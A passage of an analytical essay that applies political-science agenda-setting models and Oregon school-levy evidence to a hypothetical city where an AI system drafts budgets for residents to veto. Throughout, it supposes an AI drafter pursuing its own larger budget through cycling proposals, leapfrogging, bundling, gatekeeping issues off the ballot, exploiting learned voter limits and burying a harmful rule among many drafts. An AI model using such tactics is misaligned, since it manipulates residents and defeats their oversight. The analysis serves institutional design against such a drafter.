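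Steven Matthews built a model of this problem in 1989. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) explains the model with an example of four kinds of president, which can be adapted to the city. Suppose a residents' federation knows the median voter's ideal point and speaks for her before the AI system drafts the budget. The default is 30 and the drafter wants 90. The drafter thinks there are four possibilities for the median voter's ideal point.

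| Median voter's ideal point | Chance | Accepts 90? | Accepts 60? | What the federation tells the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3 in 10 | Yes | Yes | She will accept 90 |
| 65 | 1 in 10 | Yes | Yes | She will refuse 90 (a bluff) |
| 45 | 2 in 10 | No | Yes | She will refuse 90 |
| 25 | 4 in 10 | No | No | She will refuse 90 |

If the federation said nothing, the drafter would propose a budget of 90. That budget has a 40 per cent chance of passing and would bring a gain of 60 if it passed, so its expected gain is 24. A budget of 60 has a 60 per cent chance of passing but would bring a gain of only 30, so its expected gain is 18.

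A threat rules out the voter at 85, because she prefers 90 to 60 and the federation has no reason to threaten on her behalf. The remaining possibilities had a combined probability of seven in ten before the threat. A proposal of 90 now has a one-in-seven chance of passing and an expected gain of about 8.6, while 60 has a three-in-seven chance and an expected gain of about 12.9, so the drafter proposes 60.

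The voter at 65 benefits from bluffing. She would have accepted 90 but prefers 60, and the drafter cannot tell her apart from the voter at 45, who would have refused 90. The threat can also fail to prevent a refusal, because a median voter whose ideal point is 25 votes down the compromise of 60 as well.

Matthews showed that such talk can lead to at most two different proposals, the drafter's favourite and one compromise. He also showed that threats may have no effect. If the federation threatens a veto regardless of what the median voter wants, the drafter learns nothing from the threat and ignores it.

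In a rival model by Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao, everyone knows what the president wants, and a threat works because breaking a public promise would hurt him. A president who has promised "no new taxes" may have to veto a tax that he would otherwise have signed. Cameron and colleagues compared the two models with the histories of 443 bills from 1945 to 1992, including 162 that presidents vetoed. They found that Matthews's model fit the data better.

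Actual vetoes seem to bring concessions too. According to Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of anonymous student notes on *Veto Bargaining*, Congress made concessions in 80 per cent of the bills it passed again after a veto. This doesn't mean a veto had an 80 per cent chance of improving a bill, because Congress abandoned some vetoed bills and may have been more willing to revive those on which it could compromise. Congress might also have asked for too much in the first bill so that it had something to give up.

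Guenther and Kernell, in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, also found significant compromises in the bills that reached the president. They criticise the usual model for treating Congress as a single actor that can force a barely acceptable bill on the president. Congress has two chambers, and a president can exploit differences between them. A city with one AI drafter would be closer to the usual model than Congress is, so the AI could more easily force barely acceptable policies on residents.

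Residents are also less able than a president to make threats. A president knows what he wants and speaks for himself, whereas the median voter probably doesn't know she is the median voter. A federation would have to persuade the drafter that it spoke for her, and its most active members may have quite different views from hers. Residents could exaggerate their objections in surveys, but this would help them only if the drafter could not work out what they really thought.

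### How well AI can predict what people want

Prediction of this kind has improved, though some of the figures make the improvement look larger than it is. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When the people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. The 85 per cent accuracy often mentioned in reports of the study is the first figure divided by the second.

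This comparison is fair, since no system can predict answers that people give almost at random. But the model still got nearly a third of individual answers wrong, even after a long interview that few residents would agree to give their city.

Later tests were less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies on AI "digital twins" of people who had answered hundreds of questions about themselves. The twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but simulated people built only from age, sex and similar facts were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was only about 0.2. A system can score well on accuracy by giving everyone a nearly average answer, even if it hardly distinguishes one person from another. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones.

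*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project in which GPT-4 wrote new statements about abortion policy and predicted which ones participants would support. Afterwards, 84 per cent of participants said that the statement GPT-4 had assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. This shows that people recognised their opinions in a well-written text, but people may agree with a text and still not vote for it once they see the alternative. The paper also describes research that tried to predict individual political preferences from a survey on Brazil's 2022 election, so that a model could eventually stand in for each voter.

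A drafter needs to predict how the median voter will vote, not how every resident will, so errors about individuals matter less if they cancel out. If the system overestimates the amount one resident wants by ten million and underestimates another's by the same amount, it may still estimate the median correctly. Errors in the same direction are more dangerous for the drafter, and they can arise if, for example, its data come mostly from people who complain. Such errors double in the limit, which is 2m − q. If the system places m, the median voter's ideal point, 3 too high, it places the limit 6 too high.

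Simulated opinions also tend to vary less than real ones, as James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 when they compared ChatGPT's answers with an American election survey. This may not matter to a drafter that needs only a simple majority, because it only has to predict the middle voter correctly. If it needs 60 per cent of the vote, the decisive voter is some way from the middle. The simulation would place her too close to it, and the drafter would overestimate how large a budget she will accept.

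All of these studies used models that are now old. Newer ones may predict better, and a city system could also use its own vote results, including how close each vote was. The system would always face some uncertainty, because residents change their minds between the draft and the vote, and some do not decide until they read the ballot. But the survey example suggests that a drafter can take most of the available gain without perfect knowledge. A drafter that knew the median voter's ideal point to within a range of 5 left her with less than half of what she gained when the drafter was guessing.

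### When better prediction serves citizens

The same improvement would help residents if the drafter aimed only to get as close as possible to the median voter's ideal point, m. If it knows only that m lies between 40 and 60, it proposes 50, which always passes. On average, this proposal is 5 away from m, and the median voter gains 15. If the drafter knows m exactly, it proposes m, and her average gain rises to 20.

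So perfect prediction leaves the median voter 5 better off if the drafter is well-meaning, and 11.25 worse off if it wants the largest possible budget. If those were the only two possibilities, she should want the drafter to know her ideal point only if she were at least 69 per cent sure it was well-meaning. The figure depends on the numbers in the example, and a drafter that wanted slightly more than she did would harm her much less than one that wanted 90. But a city that cannot check its drafter's aims has a reason to be careful about what it lets the drafter learn.

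In the setter model, residents can't tell the drafter what they want without also revealing what they would put up with. The default is public, so anyone who knows the median voter's ideal point can work out the most she will accept. Real preferences are less regular than the model assumes, and someone may hate overspending much more than underspending. Even so, a system that has studied residents closely enough to serve them well will have learned a good deal about their limits.

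Who holds the information may therefore matter as much as how accurate it is. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes an assistant that learns a citizen's political views, votes as she would and asks her when it is unsure. According to the article, a popular idea can now fail at the ballot because its wording is slightly off, and proxies could let citizens choose from many options instead. Such a proxy could help a resident understand a transport budget and recognise a bad one. But if the drafter could read the proxy's records, they would show it what she would accept before she had seen the budget.

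Even when a drafter means well, predicting residents' opinions may prevent the discussions that would change them. AI Frontiers raises the concern that people form their preferences partly by arguing with one another, and may lose the habit if a system tells them what they think. A resident who opposes a bus lane today might support it after hearing from a neighbour who takes the bus to dialysis. If a drafter predicts her present opinion perfectly, it will leave the bus lane out, and the two of them may never have the conversation. Lazar and Manuali, who reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions but see a place for them in the public discussion beforehand. A drafter could also use what it knows to change residents' opinions instead of following them. That is a different danger from the one in this example, where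 the median voter's ideal point stays fixed.

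## Repeated proposals, bundles and matters never proposed

The setter model allows one vote, but an AI system that can write a new budget overnight makes it practical to hold several. A city might let its drafter make several proposals for the same year and keep whichever plan residents approved last. If plans differ only on a single scale, this would not help a drafter that already knows what residents want. In the first vote it gets the most that the median voter will accept, and she then refuses anything higher. David Primo proved in 2002 that, on a single scale, a series of proposals to one veto player gets the proposer no more than a single proposal would. Repeated proposals help the drafter when plans differ in several respects, or when it has to find out what residents will accept.

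### Majority cycles

Suppose a city has four possible transport plans. Z is last year's plan, which stays in force if residents approve nothing else, and W is the plan the drafter wants. Three residents vote, and two votes are enough to pass a plan.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Z | W | X | Y |
| Ben | X | Y | Z | W |
| Cleo | Y | Z | W | X |
| Drafter | W | X | Y | Z |

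Each resident ranks the plans consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ben and Cleo prefer Y to Z, Ana and Ben prefer X to Y, Ana and Cleo prefer W to X, and all three prefer Z to W.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey pointed out that a drafter could exploit such a circle. If residents compare only the two plans in front of them, the drafter can propose Y, then X, then W. Each proposal passes, and the residents end up with a plan they all like less than the one they started with. McKelvey also showed that when policies vary along two or more dimensions, chains of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other.

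Residents who think ahead are harder to steer. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast assumed in 1984 that the drafter publishes its whole list of proposals in advance and that voters work out where each vote will lead. With the list Y, X, W, far-sighted residents approve Y and then refuse X, because X would lose to W in the last vote, and Ben and Cleo prefer Y to W. The drafter does better with the list X, Y. If residents refuse X, Y will beat Z in the second vote, so Ana and Ben approve X to avoid Y.

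The drafter can't get W with any published list. Under Shepsle and Weingast's general rule, a drafter can't reach a policy that the default "covers". The default covers a policy if a majority prefers the default to that policy and every policy that can beat the default can also beat that policy. Z covers W because residents prefer Z to W, and Y, the only plan that beats Z, also beats W.

### A drafter that need not publish its list

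In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the drafter chooses each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. Voters still think ahead. In the four-plan example, which comes from this paper, the drafter now gets W, even though it can't bind itself to future proposals.

The explanation starts with the last vote. If Z is still in force, the drafter proposes Y, the only plan that can beat Z. The drafter proposes X if Y is in force, and W if X is in force. Everyone can foresee this, so they can also work out what will happen with two votes left, and then with three.

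| Plan in force | Result with one vote left | Result with two votes left | Result with three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |

The drafter opens with Y. If Y passes, the two remaining votes lead to W. If Y fails, Z stays in force and the two remaining votes lead to X. Ana and Cleo prefer W to X, so they vote yes, although Y is the plan Ana likes least.

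In the second vote, the drafter proposes X against Y. Approval leads to W and refusal to X, so Ana and Cleo vote yes again. The third vote is openly between W and X, and they pass W.

All three residents would be better off keeping Z by refusing every proposal, but they can't trust one another to keep refusing. If Z survived until the last vote, Ben and Cleo would approve Y, which they both prefer to Z. Ana likes Y least, so in the second vote she would help Ben pass X instead. Cleo likes X least, so she joins Ana in the first vote to pass W. Any two of them could stop the drafter with a binding agreement to vote no, but the model includes no way to enforce one.

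The result depends on what Ali and colleagues call *manipulability*. A choice is manipulable if, for every policy other than the drafter's favourite, there is another policy that both the drafter and a majority of voters prefer to it. If a choice is manipulable, the drafter gets its favourite policy from any default, given enough rounds. If not, there are some defaults from which the drafter cannot get its favourite policy.

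### When the result fails

With a limited number of plans, the drafter may need up to one fewer round than there are plans. The plans must also differ on enough dimensions. On a single scale, no majority will help the drafter move policy from the median voter's ideal point towards its own. With two dimensions, the choice isn't manipulable if the drafter wants something outside the range spanned by the residents' ideal points. With three or more, Ali and colleagues prove that the choice is almost always manipulable, provided that people judge a plan by its distance from their ideal point. A budget that sets separate amounts for buses, roads and cycle lanes already has three dimensions.

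The drafter eventually gets the policy it wants even if residents' ideal points lie close together and far from its own, but it may need many rounds. Suppose every resident's ideal point lies within 1 unit of some central plan. A majority has to prefer each new policy to the one it replaces, so each extra round can move the policy at most 2 units further from the central plan. A drafter that wanted to end 40 units further out than the default would need at least 20 rounds. A city whose residents broadly agree could therefore protect itself fairly well by allowing only two or three rounds.

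The process must also have a fixed end. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, compares this result with a process that continues until the drafter loses a vote or proposes the plan already in force. In that process, residents refuse X when Y is in force, because the drafter could not commit to stopping at X and would go on to W. Starting from Z, the drafter gets Y if there is one vote, X if there are two and W if there are three, but only Y if there is no last vote. A drafter without a deadline therefore has a reason to invent one, though the start of the budget year would normally provide it.

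The theorem assumes more foresight than most residents have, but McKelvey's example shows that short-sighted residents are no safer. The theorem also assumes that voters cannot organise, which is more doubtful. Parties and unions exist partly to make people keep agreements like the one Ana, Ben and Cleo needed. A panel of residents who spend a week together could make such a pact too, but they could also get through three rounds of voting in that week, which a whole city could not.

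Legislatures provide some indirect evidence. Ali and colleagues cite findings that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural powers. Both findings fit the theory, but they would also fit much weaker agenda power than the theorem describes.

### Bundles and side-payments

The drafter's task is easier when the proposals are about money. Suppose three districts each have one vote and €10 million for street repairs, and the drafter wants to spend all €30 million on a showpiece tram station. Suppose also that a district votes yes if it would get the same amount whether or not the proposal passes.

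In the last round, the drafter can take the North's money because the East and the West lose nothing and their two votes are enough. With two rounds left, the North expects to lose its money even if the first proposal fails, so it has no reason to oppose a plan that also takes the East's money, and the West still loses nothing. With three rounds left, the North and the East both expect to lose everything if they refuse, so they let the drafter take the West's share as well.

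Ali and colleagues show that this works whenever the drafter can move benefits from one voter to others and no single voter can block a proposal. The result assumes that voters settle ties consistently, and the drafter may get less if they don't. If q of n voters must approve, the drafter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any requirement up to two-thirds, and five if 80 of 100 residents must agree. So although a higher majority requirement reduced the estimated spending of New York's school districts in a single vote, it would only delay a drafter that could keep making proposals.

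The citizens' veto does not help the West here, because only a majority can use it. If the West had its own veto, it could keep its €10 million by refusing every proposal.

The drafter has a reason to add issues or payments to a proposal, because they give it more ways to find a change that some majority would accept. A dispute about fares and parking has two dimensions. Adding road repairs gives it a third, which can make the whole choice manipulable even if the drafter is already satisfied with the city's road repairs.

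Bundling can also work in a single vote. Suppose the median voter values new buses at 20 points and would lose 15 points from the tram station. If she could vote on each separately, she would approve the buses and refuse the station. If the drafter offers only the package, she gains 5 points by approving both.

A single-subject rule would prevent some bundling. Most American states apply one to laws, and Switzerland requires popular initiatives to keep to one subject. Under a strict rule, the drafter could not attach a property-tax rebate to the tram station. If residents voted separately on every dimension of the budget, and their views on buses did not depend on what happened to roads, the drafter would face the ordinary limit of the setter model on each vote.

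But courts are unlikely to treat buses and roads as different subjects, and a budget for a single subject can still take money from one district and give it to another. The rule would not limit the number of rounds either, and all four plans in the earlier example could concern only buses. A very strict rule would also prevent useful packages. For example, residents might agree to close a street to cars only if the same vote guaranteed them a bus.

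The rule also gives considerable power to whoever decides what counts as one subject. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen found in 2010 that, in American states that enforced the rule aggressively, judges upheld ballot initiatives about twice as often when their party affiliation suggested they agreed with the policy.

### Redrafting after a refusal

A drafter that does not know what residents will accept can use the votes to find out. It can propose a budget of 90, then 89, then 88, and so on until residents approve one. With a median ideal point of 50 and a default of 30, residents who judge each proposal only against the default will refuse 20 budgets and approve the next one, at 70. The drafter gets the largest budget the median voter would accept without having to predict what that is. Its uncertainty about her limit protected her in a single vote, but it no longer does when the drafter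 can keep making proposals.

Residents who expect a better offer can hold out for it. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good faces this problem. Customers who expect the price to fall will wait, so the seller ends up charging little more than its costs. Similarly, the median voter might refuse a budget of 70 because she expects an offer of 60 next. If both sides are patient, she may end up with roughly the budget she wants. Congress fits this pattern, since it made concessions in most of the bills it passed again after a veto.

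Refusing a proposal can also make the next one worse. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows this with an example of two possible voters. Converted to the city's figures, the default is 30, the drafter wants 90, and the median voter's ideal point is either 50 or 65. There is no fixed last vote, and both sides lose very little by waiting.

The drafter could get 70 if it knew that the voter's ideal point was 50, and the full 90 if it knew that her ideal point was 65. But a voter at 65 would much rather have 70 than 90, so she has a reason to refuse 90 and let the drafter believe that her ideal point is 50. A drafter that asks for less after each refusal therefore ends up with about 70 in both cases.

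Instead, the drafter can open with a budget just under 40, even though neither voter wants so little and the drafter wants far more. A voter at 50 accepts, because this is better for her than the default and she expects worse proposals if she refuses. A voter at 65 finds 40 and 90 equally bad, so she rejects anything slightly below 40 and waits. The drafter infers from her refusal that her ideal point is 65. It then proposes 90 and has no reason to come down, because a voter at 50, the only one who could have made it compromise, would already have accepted. The voter at 65 approves 90 because she prefers it to the default of 30.

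Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this *leapfrogging*. It requires voters who can find a budget too small as well as too large. It can't happen when a seller bargains over a price, because every buyer prefers a lower price and a customer willing to pay a lot would take the cheap offer first.

Suppose the drafter thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the median voter's ideal point is 65. The table leaves out the small losses from waiting.

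| What the drafter does | Budget if her ideal point is 50 | Budget if it is 65 | Drafter's expected gain | Median voter's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds one vote, on 90 | 30 (she refuses) | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| Holds repeated votes and only makes concessions | 70 | 70 | 40 | 21 |
| Holds repeated votes and leapfrogs | 40 | 90 | 45 | 10 |

The drafter does best if it can leapfrog, and it prefers a single vote to a series in which it keeps making concessions. Concessions are worth about twice as much to the median voter as leapfrogging. With these numbers, the drafter does better by leapfrogging than by making concessions only if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the median voter's ideal point is 65.

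When her ideal point could lie anywhere in a range, both patterns can be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Residents would therefore want a drafter with a reputation for giving way. There is little evidence on actual behaviour. A few Oregon school boards asked for slightly more after losing a vote, but too few did so to suggest a strategy.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner extend their result to majority votes, but only if the drafter learns whether a proposal passed and not how many people voted for it. Their result does not cover votes where the city publishes the count, as it normally would. An AI drafter could learn much more from knowing that a budget failed with 48 per cent of the vote than from knowing only that it failed.

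Residents may also know things about the city that the drafter doesn't. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies voters who each have some private information about how much change is needed. If they are all equally well informed and a proposal needs at least two votes, the drafter can in the best case do as well as if it knew everything they know. This requires very patient people with almost perfect information, and the model also allows many outcomes that are worse for the drafter.

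Evdokimov also finds that a higher voting threshold can help the drafter. Suppose one resident is much better informed than the others. She knows that the buses are in a terrible state and would like to spend 50 more than the default. If she refuses the first proposal, the drafter will conclude that the buses are fine and propose a smaller increase that enough residents would approve even then. If that increase is 40, she would get 10 less than she wants, so she will accept up to 10 more than she wants now, which is 60. With a higher threshold, the drafter has to win over a more sceptical resident, which might reduce the later proposal to 30. She will then accept up to 70 now. This happens only if residents disagree moderately, but a city that raised the threshold to protect its residents could end up with a larger budget.

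### Matters never put to a vote

A veto gives residents no power over a matter that the drafter never proposes, such as the night bus. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people also have power if they can keep an awkward issue from coming up. Political scientists had overlooked this kind of power, they argued, because they studied only the decisions that governments made. One of their examples is a professor who plans to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then stays silent.

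Matthew Crenson found that East Chicago, Indiana, began to regulate air pollution in 1949, while neighbouring Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, and Crenson concluded that the company's reputation was enough to keep the issue off the agenda for years, with hardly any open opposition from the company. Critics of this kind of research objected that nobody can reliably explain something that did not happen. Crenson's comparison of two similar cities partly meets this objection, though the cities differed in more than their largest employer.

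Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay worked out in 1983 when a committee would use such *gatekeeping* power. They looked at legislatures in which the committee decides whether to send a bill forward but other members can amend it freely. Suppose the default budget is 30, the median member's ideal is 50 and the committee's is 35. The other members would amend any bill to 50, which the committee likes less than 30, so it sends nothing and the budget stays at 30. If the others could only accept or reject the bill, the committee would propose 35 and the median member would approve it.

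A city that let residents amend drafts but not force a matter onto the ballot could therefore get less change than under a plain veto. The remedy would also have to let residents raise matters that the drafter ignores.

Christophe Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel questioned in 2006 why a majority would grant anyone gatekeeping power. They argued that true gatekeeping is rarer in legislatures than the literature assumes, since members usually have some way to get a bill past a reluctant committee. In the US House of Representatives, for instance, a majority can sign a petition to bring a bill to the floor. A city that lets only its AI system write proposals would create a stronger gatekeeper than most legislatures allow.

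An AI drafter might also keep matters off the ballot unintentionally. If it learns about problems from ticket sales and complaints, it will get little information from night-shift workers who have never had a bus service. The city could require the system to record every option it considered and dropped. This would expose some deliberate gatekeeping, but the record would omit the night bus if the system had never considered it.

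### More drafts than residents can read

An AI system reduces the work of writing drafts but not the work of checking them. A resident who spends ten hours a year reading drafts can give two hours to each of five, but only three minutes to each of 200. Even the lawyers who write bills for Congress full-time already seem to have this problem.

Fatigue can make voters more likely to reject proposals. Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson (2016) compared Californian voters who saw the same contest at different positions on the ballot, because some areas had more local questions than others. The more decisions people had already made, the more often they abstained or voted to keep things as they were. Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that 6 per cent of the propositions they studied failed because of this fatigue.

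Patent examiners seem to react the opposite way. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed American examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application. With less time, the examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents. Unlike voters, who can refuse a budget without giving reasons, examiners have to find reasons for refusing an application.

On this evidence, the effect of fatigue depends on whether approving or refusing takes less work. If residents vote on every draft, sending them many proposals will probably produce more refusals, so a drafter would improve its budgets' chances by sending fewer. If drafts take effect unless opponents collect enough signatures, doing nothing counts as approval, and the drafter gains from sending more than opponents can read. It could publish 50 harmless parking rules in the same week as a rule that closes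 two bus routes, and the people who use those buses would have to find that rule before the deadline for signatures.

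## What happens when citizens say no

Every refusal leaves some policy in force. In the city, that policy is last year's budget. A city could choose a different fallback, and its choice would affect what residents get even in years when they approve the draft.

### Why a bad default helps the drafter

Suppose again that the median voter's ideal point is 50 and the drafter wants 90. For a single vote, the setter model gives these results:

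| Default | Most the median voter will accept | Result | Distance from her ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

If the default is 10, the median voter will accept any proposal up to 90 to avoid it. If the default is 45, it is already close to what she wants, so she will refuse anything above 55. The drafter has the same goals and information in both cases, but it can get a higher proposal accepted when the default is worse for her.

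When the default is between 10 and 90, the result exceeds the median voter's ideal point of 50 by the distance between the default and 50, whether the default is above or below it. With a default of 40, the drafter proposes 60 and it passes. If the default is 60, the drafter proposes nothing and 60 stays in place.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that most voters can be better off if an agency may spend some money without their approval than if it needs their approval for everything, a result they called seemingly perverse. In the example with five residents, whose ideal points are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 90, a default of 10 produces a budget of 90. If the law let the drafter spend 45 without a vote, the budget would be 55, which every resident except the one at 90 would prefer.

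A low default also hurts residents when the drafter misjudges what they will accept. In the basic model, they get the default only if the drafter prefers it, but a real drafter will sometimes ask for too much, and residents who veto the proposal are then left with the default.

### Oregon changes its default

Oregon's school districts provide the best evidence, because the state changed what happened when voters said no, while school boards kept their right to propose. Until 1987, a district with too small a tax base could be left without enough money to run its schools if voters said no. Some districts closed their schools for several months, according to Ladha and colleagues.

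Closures were rare because voters usually gave in. Of the 42 districts in the 1971 sample that lost their first vote, 25 won the second, 13 the third and 4 the fourth. Their boards barely lowered their proposals, from an average of $985 per student at the first vote to $973 at the second. In some districts the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose, which Ladha and colleagues took as a hint that some voters switched to yes as closure approached.

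The legislature tried several ways of preventing closures without changing the default. From 1979 it split each funding request in two, so voters could approve roughly the previous level of spending and refuse anything above it. Property tax levies then rose by 17.5 per cent in 1980 and 20.5 per cent in 1981, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985). The state also subsidised homeowners' taxes on the first part but not the second, so the split ballot may not have caused the increase.

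In May 1987, 55.5 per cent of voters approved a "safety net", according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. A district that lost its vote could now levy as much tax as it had the year before, and its board had to adjust the budget to keep the schools open. Corcoran and colleagues found that the boards lost much of their leverage because of this change.

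I find this result more convincing than the earlier comparison between districts with high and low defaults, because the same districts faced both rules. But the reform took effect across the whole state at once, so other changes in the late 1980s could explain part of the effect. Districts that already had enough money without a vote can help test this, since the safety net should have made little difference to them. The Legislative Revenue Office counted 171 such districts, operating within their tax bases, in 1985–86. If proposals became smaller only in the other districts, a general trend would be an unlikely explanation.

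The new default lasted only until 1990. That November, voters approved Measure 5, a property tax limit that effectively ended local control of school finance, according to Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022). Three years is a short time to see how boards and voters would have adapted.

The safety net also changed who bore the consequences of a no vote. *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reported that 48 districts were relying on it by May 1989. The state had frozen the tax levy, not the budget, so a district could still lose money if its other income fell. The worst off may have been Josephine County, which had laid off 65 employees in two years and had no music, art or physical education teachers. It had stopped all school buses for a time, then resumed them only for pupils who lived at least five miles away. Its schools stayed open, so a taxpayer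 without children might hardly have noticed the effects of the no vote.

Voters twice refused to make the default more generous. In 1977 they rejected, by more than two to one, a safety net that would have grown by 6 per cent a year. In 1989 the legislature proposed up-to-date tax bases for about a third of the districts, again with growth of up to 6 per cent, and 58.9 per cent voted no, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. Perhaps voters wanted a default that kept schools open but still forced boards to ask for more. A simpler explanation for the 1989 vote is that the plan would have raised taxes in some areas.

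### Letting the old policy continue

The simplest rule is that existing law continues after a refusal. The drafter's power then depends on how well that law still works. If most residents are content with the parking rules, the drafter can change little. If a ten-year-old law on taxi licences does not cover driverless cars, residents may accept a poor new law because the old one has become useless.

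A refusal under this rule harms the people who were waiting for a change. A wheelchair user who can't board at her nearest stop will wait another year for a ramp because other residents thought the cycle lanes were too expensive.

The rule gives the drafter more power in an emergency, when residents are least able to resist. Suppose a flood destroys part of the tram line, and the median voter's ideal point rises from 50 to 70 while the default stays at 50. She will then accept up to 90. The city could reduce this power by letting officials repair essential services for a limited period without a vote. It should not count that spending towards next year's default, because a higher default would benefit the drafter.

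The city also has to decide whether last year's budget, when used as the default, should grow. If it rises with prices, bus drivers' wages can keep up after a refusal, but the drafter can also keep a generous budget without returning to voters. If it rises faster than prices, the drafter can get an increase without their approval. With inflation at 3 per cent, a default of 50 that grows by 6 per cent a year is worth about 67 in today's money after ten years. If the default doesn't grow at all, people who depend on services whose costs rise fastest lose most. None of these formulas covers emergency spending, such as the cost of responding to a flood.

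Oregon's failed plan of 1977 contained a useful safeguard. After voters had rejected two levy proposals, a district could have levied last year's amount plus 6 per cent, but never more than voters had just refused. Without that limit, a board that lost both votes on a 3 per cent increase could have raised the levy by 6 per cent.

### Letting the policy lapse

A *sunset clause* ends a law or programme on a fixed date unless someone renews it. *Zero-base budgeting* makes an agency justify all its spending, not only the increase over last year. Both seem to put the burden of proof on the people who want to spend.

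In 1976 a bill in the US Congress would have required government programmes to be reauthorised and reviewed from zero at least every five years. Most of its critics objected to the amount of work and to the risk that defence or the federal courts might lose their funding during a review. Romer and Rosenthal worried instead that the bill could make some agencies more powerful. If a majority in Congress could not let a programme's budget fall to zero, the agency could use the prospect of a zero budget to demand a large one.

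Romer and Rosenthal admitted that their argument about zero-base budgeting went beyond their formal model. It assumes that the agency controls the proposal and that Congress does not review it carefully. If members who want moderate spending can help write the budget, the agency has no monopoly to exploit. But Romer and Rosenthal expected committees to be least careful when they had too many reviews to do, and zero-base budgeting would create that overload. An AI that could prepare a thousand renewals in a week would make the overload worse.

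Sunset clauses work better against programmes that residents hardly want. Suppose the city spends 30 on subsidised car parks and the median voter would like to spend 10. If the subsidy continues by default, the drafter leaves it at 30. If it lapses by default, she will accept at most 20. But if she would like to spend 20, a lapse lets the drafter raise the subsidy to 40, which is worse for her than the old 30. In the setter model, if the drafter wants to spend at least as much as now, a lapse is better for the median voter only if she wants to spend less than half the current amount.

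Under this rule, a refusal does the most harm to people with no alternative to the service. A commuter with a car can manage for a month without buses, while a dialysis patient who can't drive may miss treatment. Since there is no funding to fall back on, residents in an emergency have little choice but to approve whatever is on the ballot.

Oregon partly addressed this problem. If a school would close before the next regular election date, its district could hold an extra vote, but it could not ask for more than the amount voters had last rejected.

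### A fallback that people write

The city could ask the elected council to write a fallback budget before the AI system drafts its own. Residents would then choose between the council's budget and the AI's, which sounds fair.

Suppose the council wants to spend only 20. If it sets the fallback at 20, the median voter prefers any amount up to 80 to the fallback, so the drafter proposes 80 and wins. If the council sets the fallback at 50, the median voter's preferred amount, the drafter can't get anything larger passed and residents get 50. So even a council that wants to spend much less than the public wants should set the fallback at the median voter's preferred amount. The council has to recognise this, though, and politicians who campaigned on low spending may find a fallback of 50 hard to defend.

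The council gains bargaining power, but it also has to write a complete fallback budget every year that may never be used. After a few years it would probably reuse the previous budget without updating it. Residents who refused the AI's plan might then get a budget that still paid for a bus route to a hospital that had closed. The council could prepare a plan for emergencies in advance, but it would have to guess what kind of emergency to prepare for.

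### A panel that chooses after a refusal

Alternatively, a panel of residents drawn by lot could choose the policy after a refusal. Voters would not know exactly what the panel would decide, and this uncertainty gives the drafter power even if the panel's decisions match the median voter's ideal point on average. Suppose her ideal point is 50 and she thinks the panel is equally likely to choose 40 or 60. Either choice would be 10 away from her ideal point, so she will accept up to 60 from the drafter. If she expected 45 or 55 from a larger and more representative panel, she would accept no more than 55.

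Whoever tells the panel what is possible also gains power. Twenty-five residents with a week to write a transport budget would need cost estimates and timetables, and the AI system would be the obvious source. If it offered them three complete plans to choose from, it would be setting the agenda again.

If the panel decides sensibly, residents who say no under this rule mostly lose time. But selecting and briefing the panel's members could take weeks, so the city would need another default until the panel decides. The city could keep a trained panel on call for emergencies, though a standing panel would be easier for interested parties to lobby.

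### Making the AI try again

The city could instead require the AI system to keep redrafting until residents approve something. Some policy must apply while it redrafts, and that policy is the real default, so this requirement doesn't put all the pressure on the drafter. If the old budget continues, the drafter may be able to lead residents step by step to its favourite plan, as Ali and colleagues showed for plans that differ in several respects.

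If services stop until a draft passes, residents come under the same pressure as Oregon's voters. The AI system doesn't depend on those services. The people who set its objective might lose support at the next election over a long deadlock, but bus passengers would suffer sooner. An emergency makes this imbalance worse, because the drafter has no deadline for giving way.

The right to revise a refused proposal can help or hurt the drafter. Evdokimov compares a drafter that has this right with one that has only one chance. Revising can help a drafter that is unsure how much change residents will accept, because it can follow a refusal with a smaller increase instead of getting nothing. But it may leave a drafter worse off if it is already fairly confident that residents want a large increase. With one chance, that drafter could ask for the most they would accept, whereas if it can revise,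 residents can hold out for a better offer.

### When an approved budget becomes the default

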